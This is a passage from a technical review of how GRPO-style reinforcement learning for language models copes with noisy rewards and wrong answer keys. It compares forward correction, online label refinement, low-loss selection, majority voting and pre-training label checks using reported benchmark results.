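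This can change the direction of a batch's update, because noise distorts the standard deviation more on some problems than on others. With the error rates from the example, GRPO keeps 70% of the clean update on a problem that the policy solves half the time, 56% on one it solves 10% of the time, and 47% on one it solves 90% of the time. The adjustment restores the problems' relative weights in the update.

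The test of this version fits the theory well. Qwen3-0.6B was trained on GSM8K with random flips that rewarded 20% of wrong solutions and withheld reward from 10% of right ones. It scored 75.7% without correction, 75.4% with corrected rewards alone, and 77.9% with both corrected rewards and the adjusted standard deviation. Training with error-free rewards gave 78.4%.

Most of their other experiments use Dr. GRPO, a variant that never divides by the standard deviation, so the correction again only multiplies the reward part of the update by 1/J. With 5% of wrong solutions rewarded and 15% of right ones refused, this factor is only 1.25, yet the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 60.1% to 70.6%, well above the 65.7% it reached with correct rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. I think a simpler explanation is that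 the original balance between reward and drift penalty may have suited this model badly, in which case a larger reward would have helped with or without noise.

The correction recovered less of the loss on a larger model, Qwen3-4B, which scored 52.2% on MATH with correct rewards. Random errors lowered this to 39.5% at J = 0.7 and 24.9% at J = 0.3. The correction raised those scores to 45.2% and 31.6%, recovering a little under half of the loss at J = 0.7 and about a quarter at J = 0.3.

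El Mansouri and colleagues also replaced the answer key with reward models, which are language models trained to score solutions. Correcting for the reward models' errors added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO. To estimate the error rates, the researchers set aside 1,494 problems with trusted answers and falsified half of the solutions. Training directly on those trusted answers might work just as well, given how much some models learn from a handful of problems, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

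### Why known error rates don't help with a wrong answer key

All these tests used correct reference answers and concerned random flips, format-dependent errors or faulty scoring models. The corrections fail when a reference answer is wrong but plausible. If the right answer is 12 and the reference answer is 10, a correction that uses only the reward and the average error rates still ranks 10 above 12. With a false negative rate of 50%, the forward correction gives 10 a weight of +0.5 and 12 a weight of −0.5.

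J is negative for this problem, so the proper correction would reverse the sign. But that requires knowing which problems have wrong reference answers, and anyone who knew that could just remove those problems.

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 50% plausible wrong answers and gave it the true noise rate. It did not consistently improve on GRPO. The test is somewhat doubtful because they write that every algorithm used GRPO's advantage estimator. If the forward weights were divided by the standard deviation as usual, the correction cancelled out and the run was ordinary GRPO. The example of 10 and 12 suggests that a proper implementation would have failed too.

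The correction also failed on the database queries with real annotation errors. Models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on the same queries with the errors fixed, and GPT-OSS-120B did significantly worse with the correction than without it.

### Other versions of GRPO at 50% noise

Zhu and Kang tried four more algorithms on the same half-wrong mathematics data:

| Algorithm | Main change to GRPO |
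|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | No division by the standard deviation, and a different weighting of long solutions |
| DAPO | More room for probabilities to rise than to fall, and no groups with identical rewards |
| TIS | DAPO plus a correction for differences between the sampling and training software |
| SAPO | Adaptive limits on the size of an update |

These four and the forward correction all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct answers. They also didn't help when the model had several attempts at a problem. On AIME, accuracy began to fall after about 400 steps, as it did with ordinary GRPO. Solutions stayed short, and those from TIS and DAPO were often shorter than GRPO's, possibly because both algorithms penalise overlong solutions.

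None of the four can detect a wrong reference answer. DAPO is the most likely to help, because it discards groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. This removes problems with unreachable answers and replaces them in the batch with more useful ones. But a plausible wrong answer usually produces mixed rewards, so DAPO keeps the problem. DAPO also discards correctly labelled problems that the policy always solves, so the share of corrupted problems in a batch could even rise as the policy improves. Zhu and Kang's comparison covers only plausible wrong answers, so it doesn't show how much DAPO would recover with unreachable ones.

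### Replacing stored answers during training

The online label refinement of Yang and colleagues changes the answer key itself. It relies on the early phase of training, when the policy gets better at corrupted problems along with clean ones. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. During the first five passes through the data, train on the stored answer. At each pass, record the majority answer among the eight rollouts and its share of them.
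2. After that, fit a straight line to the recorded shares and check that it rises by more than 0.05 per pass.
3. Check that the current majority answer is also the one that has won most often so far.
4. If both conditions hold, use the majority answer as the reference at this step. Otherwise use the stored answer.

Suppose the answer key has 10, but the right answer is 12, which wins the first five votes with 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 rollouts out of eight. The line fitted to 12's share of the rollouts rises by 0.075 per pass, so 12 replaces 10. If 12 had won with five rollouts every time, the slope would be zero and 10 would stay, although the evidence for 12 would be at least as good. The procedure adds almost no computation, because training produces the rollouts anyway.

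The table gives the average of Qwen3-4B-Base on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Noise level | Unreachable, GRPO | Unreachable, with refinement | Plausible, GRPO | Plausible, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

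All ten scores improved, so the method very probably helps. It brought the model back to the level of the run with 10% noise when 50% of the answers were unreachable, but only back to the untrained model's score of 24.8% when 90% were plausible wrong answers.

The size of the gain is much less certain, because it depends heavily on the slope threshold. At 50% noise, Yang and colleagues also tried five thresholds other than 0.05, ranging from 0 to 0.2. With plausible wrong answers, these gave averages of 35.4 to 37.4%, compared with 35.5% for plain GRPO. With unreachable ones, they gave 37.7 to 40.2%, compared with 36.1%. The typical gain at these thresholds was about one point for plausible answers and three for unreachable ones, compared with the six and nine in the table at 0.05.

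The two runs at 0.05 may partly have been lucky, since there is no obvious reason for that threshold to work so much better than both 0.025 and 0.075. Larger models gained less even at 0.05. At 50% noise, refinement added 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B-Base with plausible answers and 0.3 with unreachable ones. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it added 1.1 and 0.7 points, respectively. The gains for Qwen3-4B-Base also shrank, to 3.6 points with plausible answers and 5.6 with unreachable ones, when it trained on 4,000 problems instead of 800.

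### When a confident majority is wrong

In the run with 50% plausible wrong answers, the majority answer was right on more than 90% of the problems that met both conditions and less than 70% of the others. Dropping either condition lowered the accuracy of the selected answers by about 20 percentage points.

But these methods can't distinguish a right answer from a mistake that is becoming more common. If the answer key correctly lists 12 and the policy increasingly answers 10, the method can overwrite the correct entry. If the key already lists 10, rewarding that answer makes it more common, and the method may then confirm the error.

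Yang and colleagues prove that wrong replacements become exponentially rarer as the number of rollouts grows, assuming that the right answer is more probable than any other. When a wrong answer is the most probable, as is common on hard problems, more rollouts make it more likely to be chosen. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the majority was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. Label refinement should therefore work best on problems that the policy can already nearly solve.

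### Why low loss doesn't identify correct answers

In image classification, neural networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones. Examples with a low loss are therefore more likely to have correct labels, and training mainly on them can reduce the effect of noise. Yang and colleagues tried this and several other standard methods at 50% noise. Each cell gives the mathematics average followed by the average on three multiple-choice tests, in per cent:

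| Method | Plausible wrong answers | Unreachable wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.5 / 49.1 | 36.1 / 57.2 |
| Low-loss selection | 18.1 / 22.9 | 36.6 / 51.6 |
| Random selection | 34.8 / 35.5 | 38.0 / 55.0 |
| Label smoothing | 35.1 / 42.4 | 37.9 / 57.9 |
| Confidence penalty | 36.6 / 56.2 | 38.1 / 58.4 |
| Online label refinement | 41.9 / 53.9 | 44.9 / 61.0 |

Selecting low-loss problems did worse than choosing problems at random. In GRPO, the loss doesn't measure how well the policy agrees with the reference answer. An unreachable reference answer such as 9999 makes the loss zero, so the problem looks perfectly labelled. A problem the policy always solves also has zero loss, and the model learns nothing from either. Even when rewards are mixed, the advantages in a group sum to zero, so if every rollout has equal weight, the loss starts near zero whatever the reference answer is.

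This explains why low loss is a useless guide, but not why selecting by it left the model scoring lower than before training when the wrong answers were plausible.

The confidence penalty discourages the policy from putting too much probability on a few tokens. Its mathematics scores were modest, but when the wrong reference answers were plausible, it raised the multiple-choice average by 7.1 points, more than label refinement did. This fits the evidence that training a model on its own mistakes concentrates its probability on fewer tokens.

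### Training without an answer key

Majority-vote training uses no answer key, so it is a useful baseline for judging whether a key helps. In the same set-up, it averaged 36.9% on mathematics, about the same as GRPO with half of the answers wrong. On the multiple-choice tests, it averaged 57.7%, 8.6 points above GRPO with 50% plausible wrong answers. Training with a half-wrong key was therefore about as effective as training without one for mathematics, and possibly less effective for other subjects.

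A half-wrong answer key can still be useful. Label refinement combines the stored answers with majority votes. When the wrong answers were unreachable, it beat majority voting at every threshold Yang and colleagues tried, but when they were plausible, it clearly did so only at a threshold of 0.05.

Some methods without labels are risky alternatives. Three methods that reward the model for confidence in its own output averaged 17.3 to 20.6%, below the untrained model. Majority voting can also fail in longer training. In a run Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

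A small amount of outside checking can prevent much of this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In another, the majority answer counted only if the program Lean could verify a formal proof of it. This method averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% for training on the real answers. These experiments started with no answer key, but the same checks could presumably help with an unreliable one.

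### Checking the answers before training

Gupta and Joshi conclude that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong reference answers. Label refinement is arguably an exception, but the evidence for rechecking is stronger. Correcting the database queries helped all five of Zhu and Kang's models, while the forward correction brought no consistent gain on the uncorrected queries.

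Correcting the queries was slow and took a lot of expert work, because two researchers had to agree on every change. They needed a third only twice.

A strong language model can do most of the checking in mathematics. When Zhu and Kang verified their wrong labels this way, people inspected only samples of 100. The paper doesn't report what the checking cost.

Problems with suspect reference answers can be deleted rather than repaired, because losing a problem usually does little harm. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and that a check flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Deleting the flagged problems leaves 765 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which lowers the noise level from 15% to about 4%.

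The average does not show which reference answers the checking model misjudges. The right answers it wrongly flags are likely to belong to hard problems, which may be the most useful for training. If it resembles the policy, it will also tend to miss the mistakes the two share, and these are the plausible wrong answers that do the most damage. A stronger model from another family should miss fewer of them.
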